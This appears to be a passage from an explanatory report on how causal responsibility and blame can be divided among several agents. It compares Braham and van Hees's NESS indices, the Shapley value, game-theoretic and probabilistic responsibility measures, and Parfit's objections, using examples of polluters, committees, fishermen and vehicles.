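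This count gives what Braham and van Hees call an act's overall causal contribution. They want more than a ranking, because a judge who knows only that A contributed more than B doesn't know how much more A should pay. They also want each agent's share to be 1 if the act was necessary and sufficient by itself and 0 if it was not a NESS condition, and they want the shares to sum to 1. Dividing each agent's count by the total for all agents meets these requirements.

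- Strong NESS index: Mᵢ / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ), where Mᵢ is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain agent i's act.
- Weak NESS index: Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), where Cᵢ is the number of sufficient sets that need agent i's act.

In both cases, the sets contain only acts that the agents performed. On the river, the weak index gives A a share of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The strong index gives A 1/3 and each of the others 2/9, but the degree of responsibility was the same for all four.

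### The five voters

Braham and van Hees reject the strong index, although it is the natural choice given that most legal writers favour the strong test. They do so because of a case in which a committee of five chooses between x and y. Option x wins if voter 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for x.

There are five minimal sufficient sets. One consists of voter 1 alone, and the other four are the possible groups of three among the remaining voters. Voter 1 belongs to one minimal set and each other voter belongs to three, so the counts add up to 1 + 4 × 3 = 13.

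The weak index also includes larger sets. A set needs voter 1 if it contains voter 1 and at most two of the others, and there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 such sets. A set needs voter 2 only if it contains voter 2 and exactly two of voters 3 to 5, but not voter 1. There are three such sets, and likewise three for each of voters 3 to 5, so the total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23.

| Measure | Voter 1 | Each of voters 2–5 |
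|---|---|---|
| Strong NESS index | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Weak NESS index | 11/23 | 3/23 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The strong index gives the smallest share to voter 1, the only voter who could have carried the decision alone. Braham and van Hees think this is unreasonable, because voter 1 can do everything the others can, and without help. The problem gets worse as the committee grows. With ten ordinary voters instead of four, the strong index gives voter 1 a share of 1/361 and each of the others 36/361. The weak index still gives voter 1 the largest share, about 0.13 against 0.09 for each of the others.

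One possible objection to the weak index is that it inflates voter 1's count with sets that contain useless members, such as the set of voters 1 and 2, to which voter 2 adds nothing. Braham and van Hees reply that lifting a trunk while a child picks up twigs is a different event from lifting it without the child there. This is not very convincing as metaphysics, but there is a better arithmetical defence. Adding a bystander who makes no difference doubles every agent's count, since each set can now be counted with or without the bystander, so every share stays the same. The extra sets affect the shares only when their members could have made a difference, and then they reflect how often an act suffices without much help.

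Every voter has the same degree of responsibility, 1/3, because two others must switch to y before any voter becomes decisive. Voter 1 becomes decisive if two of the others switch, and voter 2 becomes decisive if voter 1 and one of the other three switch.

Like degrees rescaled to sum to one, the indices can fail to reflect how many acts the outcome needed. When all acts count equally, each member of a group of six gets 1/6 whether the outcome needed all six acts or only one.

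### Firms, toxins and the inner game form

Counting agents' acts also raises the question of what a single act is. Braham and van Hees imagine three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river, where any one toxin is enough to kill all the fish. Each firm gets a share of 1/3 on either index. Then firm 1 buys firm 3's business and dumps both firms' toxins. The river receives the same toxins as before, but there are now only two polluters, so each gets 1/2. The sale raises firm 2's share, though firm 2 had no part in it, and leaves firm 1 with less than the 2/3 that it and firm 3 had between them.

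They solve this by counting acts instead of firms. They list every act the agents performed and imagine a separate player for each, who can either perform that act or do nothing relevant. They call this the inner game form. They then compute the index for these imaginary players and give each real agent the sum of the shares of its acts. Firm 1 performed two of the three acts, so it gets 2/3, and firm 2 gets 1/3. The method assumes that doing less can never bring about the outcome, so it doesn't apply to a firm that dumps a toxin together with its antidote.

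The table gives firm 1's share when it dumps toxins T1 and T3 and firm 2 dumps T2. Firm 2 gets the rest.

| What kills the fish | Counting firms | Counting acts, strong index | Counting acts, weak index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one toxin | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three toxins together | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| T1 alone, or T2 and T3 together | 1 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Where the harm needs all three toxins, counting acts implies that the two firms did not contribute equally, which settles the question left open earlier. In the last row, firm 1 could have killed the fish alone, while firm 2 could neither have killed them alone nor saved them. Counting firms therefore gives firm 2 no share, but counting acts gives it one, because T2 and T3 would have been enough without T1.

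Braham and van Hees extend the method to cases where firms dump different amounts of the same toxin. Suppose firm 1 dumps 2 litres and firm 2 dumps 0.5 litres, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. They divide the waste into units of 0.5 litres and treat each unit as a separate act. Any two of the five units are enough to kill the fish, so each unit gets a share of 1/5, which gives firm 1 a share of 4/5 and firm 2 a share of 1/5.

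Since the units are interchangeable, a firm's share is its fraction of the total waste, whatever the threshold. Firm A's share is 1/2 if its two tonnes are one act but 2/5 if they are two acts of one tonne each, and its neighbours' shares change too.

An example from Wright, discussed by Halpern, shows how much this choice can matter. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause, because it is not necessary to any sufficient set. If the first could have discharged any amount, the second's discharge is a cause, because it would have made the difference if the first had discharged only 4 units. The weak index gives the second defendant a share of 0 in the first case, but 13/28 if each unit is treated as a separate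 act.

Halpern suggests that the answer should depend on the first defendant's options. It makes sense to allow only 0 and 15 if the defendant worked an on/off switch, and every amount in between if the defendant controlled a tap. This rule is sensible, but it makes the second defendant's share depend on whether the first had a switch or a tap. Braham and van Hees assume that each case has exactly one appropriate inner game form.

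### Causal shares and voting power

Braham and van Hees show that their strong and weak NESS indices are versions of two indices that political scientists already used to measure the power of each member of a voting body. Manfred Holler's index counts the minimal winning coalitions to which a member belongs. The normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without the member. If we treat each act as a voter and each sufficient set as a winning coalition, Holler's index becomes the strong NESS index and the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index becomes the weak one. An agent's causal share is the sum of the power of its acts.

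A power index normally covers every way the whole body might vote, whereas a causal share covers only the acts that led to the outcome. The committee with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes illustrates this. The table gives the weak index for the members who vote for a proposal that needs 51 votes.

| Members in favour | 35 votes | 20 votes | First 15 | Second 15 | Third 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | – |
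| 35, 20, 15 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – | – |
| 35, 20, 15, 15 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | – |
| All five | 11/25 | 1/5 | 3/25 | 3/25 | 3/25 |

When all five members vote in favour, their shares equal their Penrose–Banzhaf power. In all the other rows, the two differ. The first member with 15 votes gets nothing when only the two largest members vote with it, because 35 + 15 is one vote short. Its share rises to 1/10 when another member with 15 votes also votes in favour, because 35 + 15 + 15 is enough without the member with 20.

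Braham and van Hees suggest using the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index to allocate responsibility for committee decisions. They decided against the best-known alternative, an index based on the Shapley value, because they doubt that one of its axioms makes sense for the causes of a single event. Holler proposes using his own index to allocate responsibility because he thinks responsibility follows from power. Braham and van Hees reject both his index and his reason, since they don't think power is either necessary or sufficient for responsibility.

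### When is a set sufficient?

Shares from counting sufficient sets depend on how "sufficient" is defined, and Halpern argues that the NESS test doesn't define it. In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it. Before the poison can work, David shoots Pamela and she dies at once. David's shot is the cause, and it preempts Claire's poison. But the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone does not, so Claire's act seems to pass the test too. If the weak index counts both acts as sufficient, Claire and David get 1/2 each, but Claire's share should be 0 and David's should be 1.

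Wright answers that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, which is false. Halpern replies that the set is sufficient without it, because Pamela ends up dead whether or not she was still alive at that point. He also asks where we would stop if we started adding conditions, since we might also need to add that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

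In a structural causal model, the choice of variables settles these questions. If the model includes a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, the shot is a cause and the poisoning is not, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Halpern sketched a version of the NESS test that uses such models. It often agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition, but he had not checked how it handles the difficult cases.

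Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, make a similar objection without formal models. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port on time. A second bridge further along has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright says the second collapse is not a NESS condition, because the ship never reached that bridge. Fumerton and Kress point out that the second bridge blocked the only channel and that the ship was below it. Together with the laws of nature, those facts guarantee that the ship would be late, so the second collapse is a NESS condition after all.

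Fumerton and Kress trace the trouble to the difference between guaranteeing something and causing it. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a flagpole's five-foot shadow guarantees that the flagpole is five feet tall, but it doesn't cause the flagpole to be that tall. Wright could require that the set be *causally* sufficient, but then he would be using causation to define causation. They think he has no good solution.

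The same difficulty affects a case often thought to favour the NESS test. One person poisons a desert traveller's keg of water, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Schultz says that the test correctly identifies the person who emptied the keg as the cause, since the traveller never drank the poison. Honoré at first denied that emptying the keg caused the death, but changed his mind after Wright and Mackie criticised his view. But if the keg held the traveller's only water, poisoning it guaranteed his death whether he drank or not. By Fumerton and Kress's reasoning, the poisoner therefore passes the test too.

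Structural models may avoid the circularity. Halpern considers the same objection to his own definition. He replies that the equations describe what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, not which event caused which, and that the definition derives the actual causes from them. This seems right, although the choice of variables still matters.

The computer scientist Sander Beckers also combines the two approaches. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2021), he shows that a definition he had proposed with Joost Vennekens amounts to a formal version of Wright's test plus a requirement that the cause make a difference to the outcome. Because that definition handled preemption badly, he weakens the requirement, and he presents the result as a natural compromise between the NESS test and counterfactual theories. Using such a definition to remove preempted acts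 before counting could improve the weak index, much as Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.

Braham and van Hees avoid these problems by assuming that we already know the relevant facts and mechanisms, such as how everyone voted and what the voting rule was. This assumption usually holds for committees, but much less often for deaths in the desert.

### Laws, chance and omissions

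The NESS test also assumes that some set of conditions guarantees the outcome. Fumerton and Kress describe a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element decays, which could happen after a minute or after two thousand years, and happens after five minutes. If the decay is truly random, nothing guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb was not a NESS condition. The but-for test correctly counts planting the bomb as a cause, but it fails too if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb set to go off ten minutes later.

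Wright had already replied to a similar example of Mackie's, a vending machine that sometimes randomly fails to deliver chocolate. According to Schultz, Wright adds the outcome of the random process, a "roll of the dice", to the set of conditions, so that the coin and the roll are sufficient together. Adding a random outcome in the same way would make planting the bomb a cause. It would also add a candidate for a share under the weak index, and we would presumably have to leave chance out because it can't be held liable.

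Omissions pose a more serious difficulty for shares. Suppose a switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. Fumerton and Kress note that the collision also would not have happened if your brother, or Bill Gates, had been carefully monitoring the switchman. A truly sufficient set has to include all these absences, so each of them is as much a NESS condition as the switchman's failure. They don't think this matters much for the law, because courts consider only wrongful conduct and narrow the list further on normative grounds.

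The choice of whose conduct to include matters more if the numbers have to sum to one. If the switchman and N other people could each have prevented the collision, the outcome needed all N + 1 omissions, and each person's share is 1/(N + 1). The switchman's share therefore shrinks towards zero as the list grows, although his degree of responsibility remains 1 because the collision depended on his failure whoever else is on the list. This means we have to decide whose conduct to include before calculating shares. Braham and van Hees assume that this is clear. When Smith crashes his car, for instance, they would ignore his partner's bad temper at breakfast, even if it made him drive less carefully. If we follow Wright and include only wrongful conduct, the shares depend on a judgement about wrongdoing, although they were supposed to measure only causation.

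The legal philosopher Michael Moore denies that a single case of causation is an instance of a general law, and holds that we simply recognise causation when we see it. On that view, belonging to a sufficient set is not what makes something a cause, so it is unclear why we should count such sets. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too much on intuition, specifically his own.

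### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Braham and van Hees warn that their values for causal shares "say nothing in general about the degree of responsibility". Blame also depends on things like who took the initiative, who had authority, who gained, and how voluntary each act was. In their example, a junior officer orders soldiers to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war while a senior officer stands by in silence. The soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer if he had spoken. The order and the silence are the only two NESS conditions, so each officer's causal share is 1/2. But the senior officer is clearly more responsible, because he had the authority to stop the execution.

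Someone can also deserve blame without a causal share. Suppose the committee's proposal will foreseeably harm someone, and the members with 35, 20 and 15 votes support it. The member with 15 votes has a share of 0, but only because no other member with 15 votes joined in. Braham and van Hees suggest that this is luck, and that the member may be to blame because the vote could have contributed under some other pattern of votes. One could measure this by averaging shares over the situations the member thought possible, as Chockler and Halpern do with degrees of responsibility. If the member thought it equally likely that one more member with 15 votes would join in or that nobody would, the expected share would be half of 1/10, or 1/20.

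Braham and van Hees also reject the excuse that one was powerless to prevent a harm. The political theorist Peter Morriss argues that people can deny all responsibility by showing that they lacked power. This would clear firm 2 in the case where T1 alone, or T2 and T3 together, can kill the fish, because the fish would have died whatever firm 2 did. Braham and van Hees think firm 2 should not be cleared, because its toxin was part of a sufficient set. Morriss's argument would also clear everyone who acted whenever there are surplus acts and each act counts equally, since none of them could have prevented the outcome alone.

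They think a causal share is useful for comparing agents whose acts are equally culpable. If dumping toxins is wrong and all else is equal, a firm that dumped two of the three toxins is more responsible than the firm that dumped one. Even then, they note, responsibility need not be a fixed amount divided among the agents. An agent may have only a partial share in causing a harm and still be fully responsible for it.

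## Dividing a group's blame with the Shapley value

The causal measures assess what each individual act contributed. Another approach first determines how much blame the agents deserve as a group for failing to avoid the outcome, then divides that blame among them.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, motivate this approach with the example of a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. All hundred overfish, and the fish die.

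Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had earlier defined an agent's blameworthiness by how much more likely the agent believed its act made the outcome, reduced if acting otherwise would have been burdensome. By that definition, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero. We can't criticise the fishermen's beliefs either, since they were right. But together they could have saved the fish, for example by lobbying for a limit on catches or installing sensors to monitor one another. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign blame to groups first and use the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

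### Averaging over joining orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and others later used it to divide shared costs. It requires a number v(S) for every possible group S of agents. Here v(S) is the blame that S deserves, which depends on what S could have done to avoid the outcome. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time, in random order. Each arrival raises the group's blame by some amount, possibly zero. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For agent i among n agents, this is

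Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, join before i.

In the committee of five from the last section, voter 1 can carry option x alone, three of the other four can carry it without voter 1, and all five vote for it. To prevent x, voter 1 and at least two others would have had to switch. Let v(S) be 1 if the group S could have prevented x and 0 otherwise. If the voters join the group in a random order, voter 1 makes the difference by joining third, fourth or fifth, because at least two others have then already joined. Voter 1's share is therefore 3/5, and the other four get 1/10 each. The shares are the same if we count the groups that could have brought x about instead of those that could have prevented it.

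The weak NESS index gave voter 1 less, 11/23, because it counts every sufficient set equally. The Shapley value instead gives every group size the same total weight, so voter 1 acting alone counts as much as the combined six sets in which voter 1 acts with two others.

In 1985 Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions, which Friedenberg and Halpern adopt for blame:

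- Efficiency: the members' blame adds up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents changes nothing, so agents with the same role get the same blame.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, it gets at least as much blame in the first scenario.

When all acts count equally, symmetry gives every agent an equal part of the group's blame, whatever the surplus.

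### What coordination would have cost

Friedenberg and Halpern calculate the group's blame from what someone believed about the situation. They compare the probability of the outcome as things stood, p, with its probability if the group had made some effort to coordinate, p′. If that effort would have cost an extra c, the group's blame is

(p − p′) × (N − c) / N,

where N sets how much costs matter. A group could usually have coordinated in several ways, and its blame is the highest value that any of them gives. A group that could have done nothing has zero blame.

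In their worked example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone agrees that it should pass, but members 1 to 5 vote no, perhaps because their constituents dislike it. The bill fails with one more no vote than necessary, so no single vote passes the but-for test.

Member 1 thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any m members could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 × m percentage points by putting social pressure on the committee, at a cost of 100 × m. Switching her own vote would have cost an extra 2,000. If all seven had applied pressure, at a cost of 700, the others would each have had a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453 even with member 1 voting no. Friedenberg and Halpern's results fit N = 5,000, which makes the group's blame 0.453 × (1 − 700/5,000)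 ≈ 0.390.

Member 1's part depends on how much she adds when she joins at each point in the order.

| Member 1 joins | Group's blame before | Group's blame after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Second | 0.101 | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| Third | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.077 |
| Fourth | 0.269 | 0.328 | 0.059 |
| Fifth | 0.328 | 0.368 | 0.039 |
| Sixth | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.020 |
| Seventh | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.003 |

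The average increase is 0.073, the figure Friedenberg and Halpern report. In a group of one or two, the best effort includes switching her vote. In larger groups, pressure works well enough that switching is not worth it.

Some of the other members hold slightly different beliefs. Member 2 could have switched for 500 instead of 2,000, and her blame is 0.120. Member 3 thought pressure would be less effective, at three points per member. That belief lowers the group's blame to 0.317 but raises her own to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when persuasion works badly. Member 6 shared member 1's beliefs and voted yes, but she still gets 0.022 of the blame because she could have pressured the others.

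Member 6's result shows that this kind of blame depends on what an agent could have done to prevent the outcome, not just on whether it took part. The calculation doesn't use the final count of five to two, so the surplus matters only if the members expected it. The division is exact only if all seven figures are based on the same beliefs. If we judge each member by her own beliefs, each figure is part of a different total, so the figures need not add up to any group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, but mention society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe as one option.

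### Responsibility in games

Many situations unfold over time, and some agents know more than others. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, represent such situations as game trees, in which each branch is a choice by a player or a chance event. They define three ways for a group to be responsible:

- Forward: from the start, the group could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen.
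- Strategic backward: at some point in the actual course of events, the group could have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- Causal backward: the group could have avoided the outcome if it had known what everyone else would do.

In each case, only the smallest such groups count. The function v(S) is then 1 if S contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and the Shapley value of v divides the blame among the agents.

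In the firing squad where one of ten marksmen has live bullets, only all ten together could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so each has a forward share and a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullets has a causal share of 1. Chockler and Halpern get the same numbers, 1/10 for blame and 1 for responsibility.

In another example, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can help one victim. Bystander 1 helps, nobody else does, and at least one victim dies. If bystanders 2, 3 and 4 would each have refused whatever the others did, each has a causal share of 1/3. The shares change if bystander 4 would have helped had bystander 3 done so. Bystander 3's help would then have been enough to save everyone, while without it bystanders 2 and 4 would both have had to help. Bystander 3's share rises to 2/3, and bystanders 2 and 4 get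 1/6 each.

The choice between the notions also determines who gets a share. If a candidate wins a secret ballot by 7–4, causal responsibility gives 1/7 to each of the seven people who voted for the winner. Forward responsibility gives 1/11 to each of the eleven voters, including the four who voted for the loser, because any six voters could have made the loser win.

Baier and colleagues also hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the bottle, even though Suzy's rock arrived first. They object that we clear Billy under the Halpern–Pearl definition by supposing that his rock misses, which is not a choice any agent makes. They say that if two assassins shoot at the same time without knowing about each other, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. That is a reasonable view about blame, but we then can't use the approach to determine which assassin killed the victim.

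If all the players together could have prevented the outcome, their shares add up to 1, so at least one of them is responsible. Individual players can still get zero, as bystander 1 does for causal responsibility. Checking whether a given group is responsible takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree can be enormous. If 1,000 agents each make one yes-or-no choice, it has 2^1000 endpoints.

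### Chance and automatic checking

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, extends the approach to outcomes that depend partly on luck. In its example, two vehicles crash on a snowy road because neither brakes. If vehicle 1 had braked, it would still have had a 0.2 chance of not stopping, and vehicle 2 would have had a 0.6 chance.

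For each group, v is the lowest probability of a crash if the group does what it actually did and everyone else tries to avoid the crash. It is 1 for both vehicles together, 0.6 for vehicle 1 alone, 0.2 for vehicle 2 alone, and 0.12 for the empty group, since both vehicles might brake and still slide. Vehicle 1 adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. Vehicle 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. Vehicle 1 has the higher degree because its brakes were more likely to work. The two degrees add up to 0.88 because nobody could have removed the remaining 0.12 of risk.

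The paper builds these degrees into a logic for describing what agents can achieve in games of chance. For example, a formula in this logic can express the claim that vehicle 2's degree of responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3, given the vehicles' strategies. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a system, can check this claim automatically, along with claims about probabilities and rewards. The problem is in PSPACE, which means that the memory required grows manageably with the size of the system. The running time may not, because the paper's algorithm goes through every group of other agents, and each extra agent doubles the number of groups.

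The degree can also serve as a penalty. The paper subtracts a multiple of each agent's degree from its reward and describes how to find strategies from which no agent would gain by deviating. A designer could use this to see whether the penalty would make the vehicles brake.

### Is additivity reasonable for a single event?

Braham and van Hees doubt the additivity axiom, which is on Shapley's original list. If we combine two games by adding the amounts that each group achieves in them, additivity requires each agent's value in the combined game to be the sum of its values in the two games. This makes sense for money, because a firm's share of the profits from two ventures can be the sum of its share in each. Braham and van Hees object that combining two situations produces an entirely different structure of causal relations. We have no reason to expect the causal shares in the new structure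 to follow from the old ones.

Suppose the two vehicles both brake. Their degrees of responsibility for getting through safely are 0.64 and 0.24, and their degrees for crashing are 0. But for the combined outcome "they get through or they crash", both degrees are 0, because one or the other was bound to happen. So the values v(S) for the two outcomes do not add up to the values for the combined outcome.

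Young's theorem partly resolves the objection because it derives the Shapley value from three conditions that don't include additivity. Friedenberg and Halpern can therefore justify the Shapley value without assuming additivity. But the Shapley value is additive however we derive it, so anyone who thinks blame isn't additive has to reject at least one of Young's conditions too.

The axiom in dispute is strong monotonicity, which Braham and van Hees's weak NESS index must violate because its shares add up to 1 and treat agents symmetrically. Suppose an outcome happens if D acts, or if A, B and C all act, and all four do. A's act is necessary in only one sufficient set, the one containing A, B and C. If D also needs help from B or C, A's act is still necessary only in that set, so A's contribution is the same. But the weak index lowers A's share from 1/10 to 1/12, because the other agents'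 counts add up to more. The Shapley value gives A 1/12 in both cases.

This seems to favour the Shapley value if an agent's share should depend only on what that agent added. Someone who sees a share as a comparison with what the others did could accept the change. Additivity also seems easier to defend for blame than for causation, since an agent's blame for two unrelated harms plausibly adds up.

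### Blame that discourages good choices

A rule for dividing blame also affects how agents behave if they try to avoid blame. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that make a series of decisions towards a common goal. The blame to divide is the gap between the team's expected score and the best score it could have achieved. They compare five rules:

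- Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made by changing its policy alone. This is a numerical version of the but-for test.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than the group could have improved.
- The Shapley value averages over joining orders.
- The Banzhaf index replaces that average with one that weights all groups equally.
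- Average participation, their own proposal, splits the improvement that each group could have made equally among those members who can make a difference in some group. It then averages over all groups.

In one of their simulations, a team of four scores points only if at least m agents choose a certain action, and none does. It takes only 5 − m wrong choices for the team to fail, so m − 1 of the four are surplus. The table gives the total blame each rule assigns, as a fraction of the team's loss. The figures follow from the definitions and match the pattern in the simulation.

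| Surplus | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Only the Shapley value always assigns blame that adds up to exactly the team's loss. Marginal contribution assigns four times the loss in total when there is no surplus and nothing otherwise, like the side-effect penalties at the start of the report.

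However, the Shapley value is not performance-monotonic. Triantafyllou and colleagues want a blame rule to have this property, which means that an agent's blame should not rise when it switches to a policy that serves the team at least as well and the others' policies stay the same. Suppose two robots make 10 deliveries if both take route A, 5 if both take route B, 4 if robot 1 takes B and robot 2 takes A, and none if robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B. When robot 1 takes B and robot 2 takes A, they fall 6 deliveries short of their best, and robot 2's Shapley blame is 0.5. If robot 2 switches to B, they fall only 5 short, but its blame rises to 2.5. Robot 2 would therefore minimize its blame by taking A, even though the team would make one fewer delivery.

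Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule avoids this problem while also being efficient, treating equal agents equally and giving zero blame to agents who make no difference to any group. Marginal contribution is performance-monotonic but not efficient. Average participation meets a weaker version of performance monotonicity and never assigns more than the team's loss, but it assigns very little blame when the surplus is large, as the table shows.

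They also consider cases where the agents' behavior isn't known exactly, and require that this uncertainty never increase an agent's blame. This follows the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, rules that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to uncertainty.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that these rules divide the blame for a team's average performance. The paper instead applies definitions of actual causation to specific events, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs.

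### Who could have coordinated with whom

All these methods rely on assumptions about which groups could have acted together. Baier and colleagues let the members of any group freely share what they know and follow a joint plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues let any group switch to its best joint policy, and the model of the two vehicles lets everyone outside a group cooperate perfectly to avoid the crash. If coordination is this easy, any 91 of the hundred fishermen could have saved the fish. Each of the hundred then gets 1/100 of the blame, even if they have never spoken to one another.

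Friedenberg and Halpern account for the cost of coordination, but this requires estimating that cost for every possible group. They acknowledge that a full model of how people might come to cooperate may be too difficult to build, so they assign costs directly to the results. Someone also has to decide who counts as an agent. If we included a politician who never fished but could easily have limited catches, she would get a large share of the blame and the fishermen's shares would shrink.

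Reducing a group's blame because its members would find it hard to coordinate can also excuse too much. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the group's blame is close to zero, and so is each fisherman's. Suppose two assassins each know that the other will fire a fatal shot, but they cannot contact each other. Neither could have saved the victim alone. If we treat coordination as impossible, the pair has no blame to divide, so both assassins get zero.

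If we assume that the two assassins could have refrained from shooting at no cost, since neither needed to coordinate with the other to do so, the pair's blame is 1 and each assassin gets 1/2. But then the fishermen could also have refrained from overfishing at no cost, and it would no longer matter whether they shared a language.

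## Arguments against dividing causation or responsibility

When two assassins fire at once and either shot is fatal, the Shapley value can give each of them half the blame. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because a killer isn't less responsible when someone else takes part. Others deny that one act can be more of a cause than another. If they are right, there are no degrees of causation for the causal measures to capture. Neither objection implies the other, because causation could come in degrees that blame doesn't follow, and we could still divide blame if causation had no degrees.

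### Crediting each rescuer with a share

The best-known argument against dividing an outcome into shares comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The first is to credit each member of a group with a share of what the group achieves.

Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and bring the miners out. Four others can do this without you. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own.

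If you join, five people save a hundred miners, so your share is 20 lives, more than the ten you could save instead. Comparing shares therefore implies that you should join. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if you join, ten people die and no additional miners are saved.

Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes away from the others' shares. Each of the other four would have a share of 25 lives without you but has 20 with you, so your joining reduces their combined share by 4 × 5 = 20. Your own share is then 20 − 20 = 0, and the revised view implies that you should save the ten.

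The repaired view fails in a second case. Only you and three others can reach the platform, and all hundred miners will die if any of you stays away. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, which is less than 50, but fifty more people die if you go elsewhere. So Parfit also counts what your joining adds to the others' shares. Each of their shares rises from 0 to 25, a total gain of 75, and your credit becomes 25 + 75 = 100.

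| Case | Your share | Change in the others' shares | Your credit | Lives you could save elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five go, four are enough | 20 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Four go, four are enough | 25 | +75 | 100 | 50 |

After both repairs, your credit is the number of lives that depend on your act, which is the but-for test again. In the second case, each of the four rescuers gets credit for a hundred lives, so the total is 400 although only a hundred people were in danger. Parfit accepts this because, on his view, each rescuer does save a hundred lives, with the help of the other three.

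This is a good argument against using shares to decide what to do. It is a weaker argument against using them to divide costs afterwards, which is what Braham and van Hees mainly had in mind. By then nobody is choosing between the miners and the ten. The problem returns if a designer uses shares to set rewards or penalties, because agents will then consider their shares when they choose.

### Wrong as part of a set

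In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither harms the victim in Parfit's sense, since he would have died anyway. If only the difference made by each single act mattered, it would follow that neither acts wrongly. Parfit considers this a mistake. He proposes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

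This requires a rule about who belongs to the set, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the death, had all acted differently. Parfit therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. His rule applies the but-for test to groups, and it anticipated the joint causes in Halpern's modified definition by three decades.

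Two of Parfit's other cases depend on this rule. In one, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that brings a painful death within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before it takes effect. The victim would have died even if only one of them had acted, so the smallest group is X and Y together, and both act wrongly. In the other, Y kills the victim only because the victim is about to die in pain and killing him will save someone else's life. Y would not have killed him without the poison, so the smallest group is X alone, and Parfit calls X the real murderer although Y did the killing. X's poison would score zero on the causal measures in the first case, because it never took effect. Parfit's group still includes X, so it is a group that could have prevented the death, and not everyone in it caused the death in the ordinary sense.

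With other thresholds there may be more than one smallest group. If five people stand on the platform and four are enough, the rescue fails if any two stay away, so there are ten smallest groups. In general, when n people act and q are enough, a smallest group has n − q + 1 members, and it is unique only when one act is enough. We could count everyone who belongs to at least one smallest group, which would include all five rescuers and exclude Fred Astaire.

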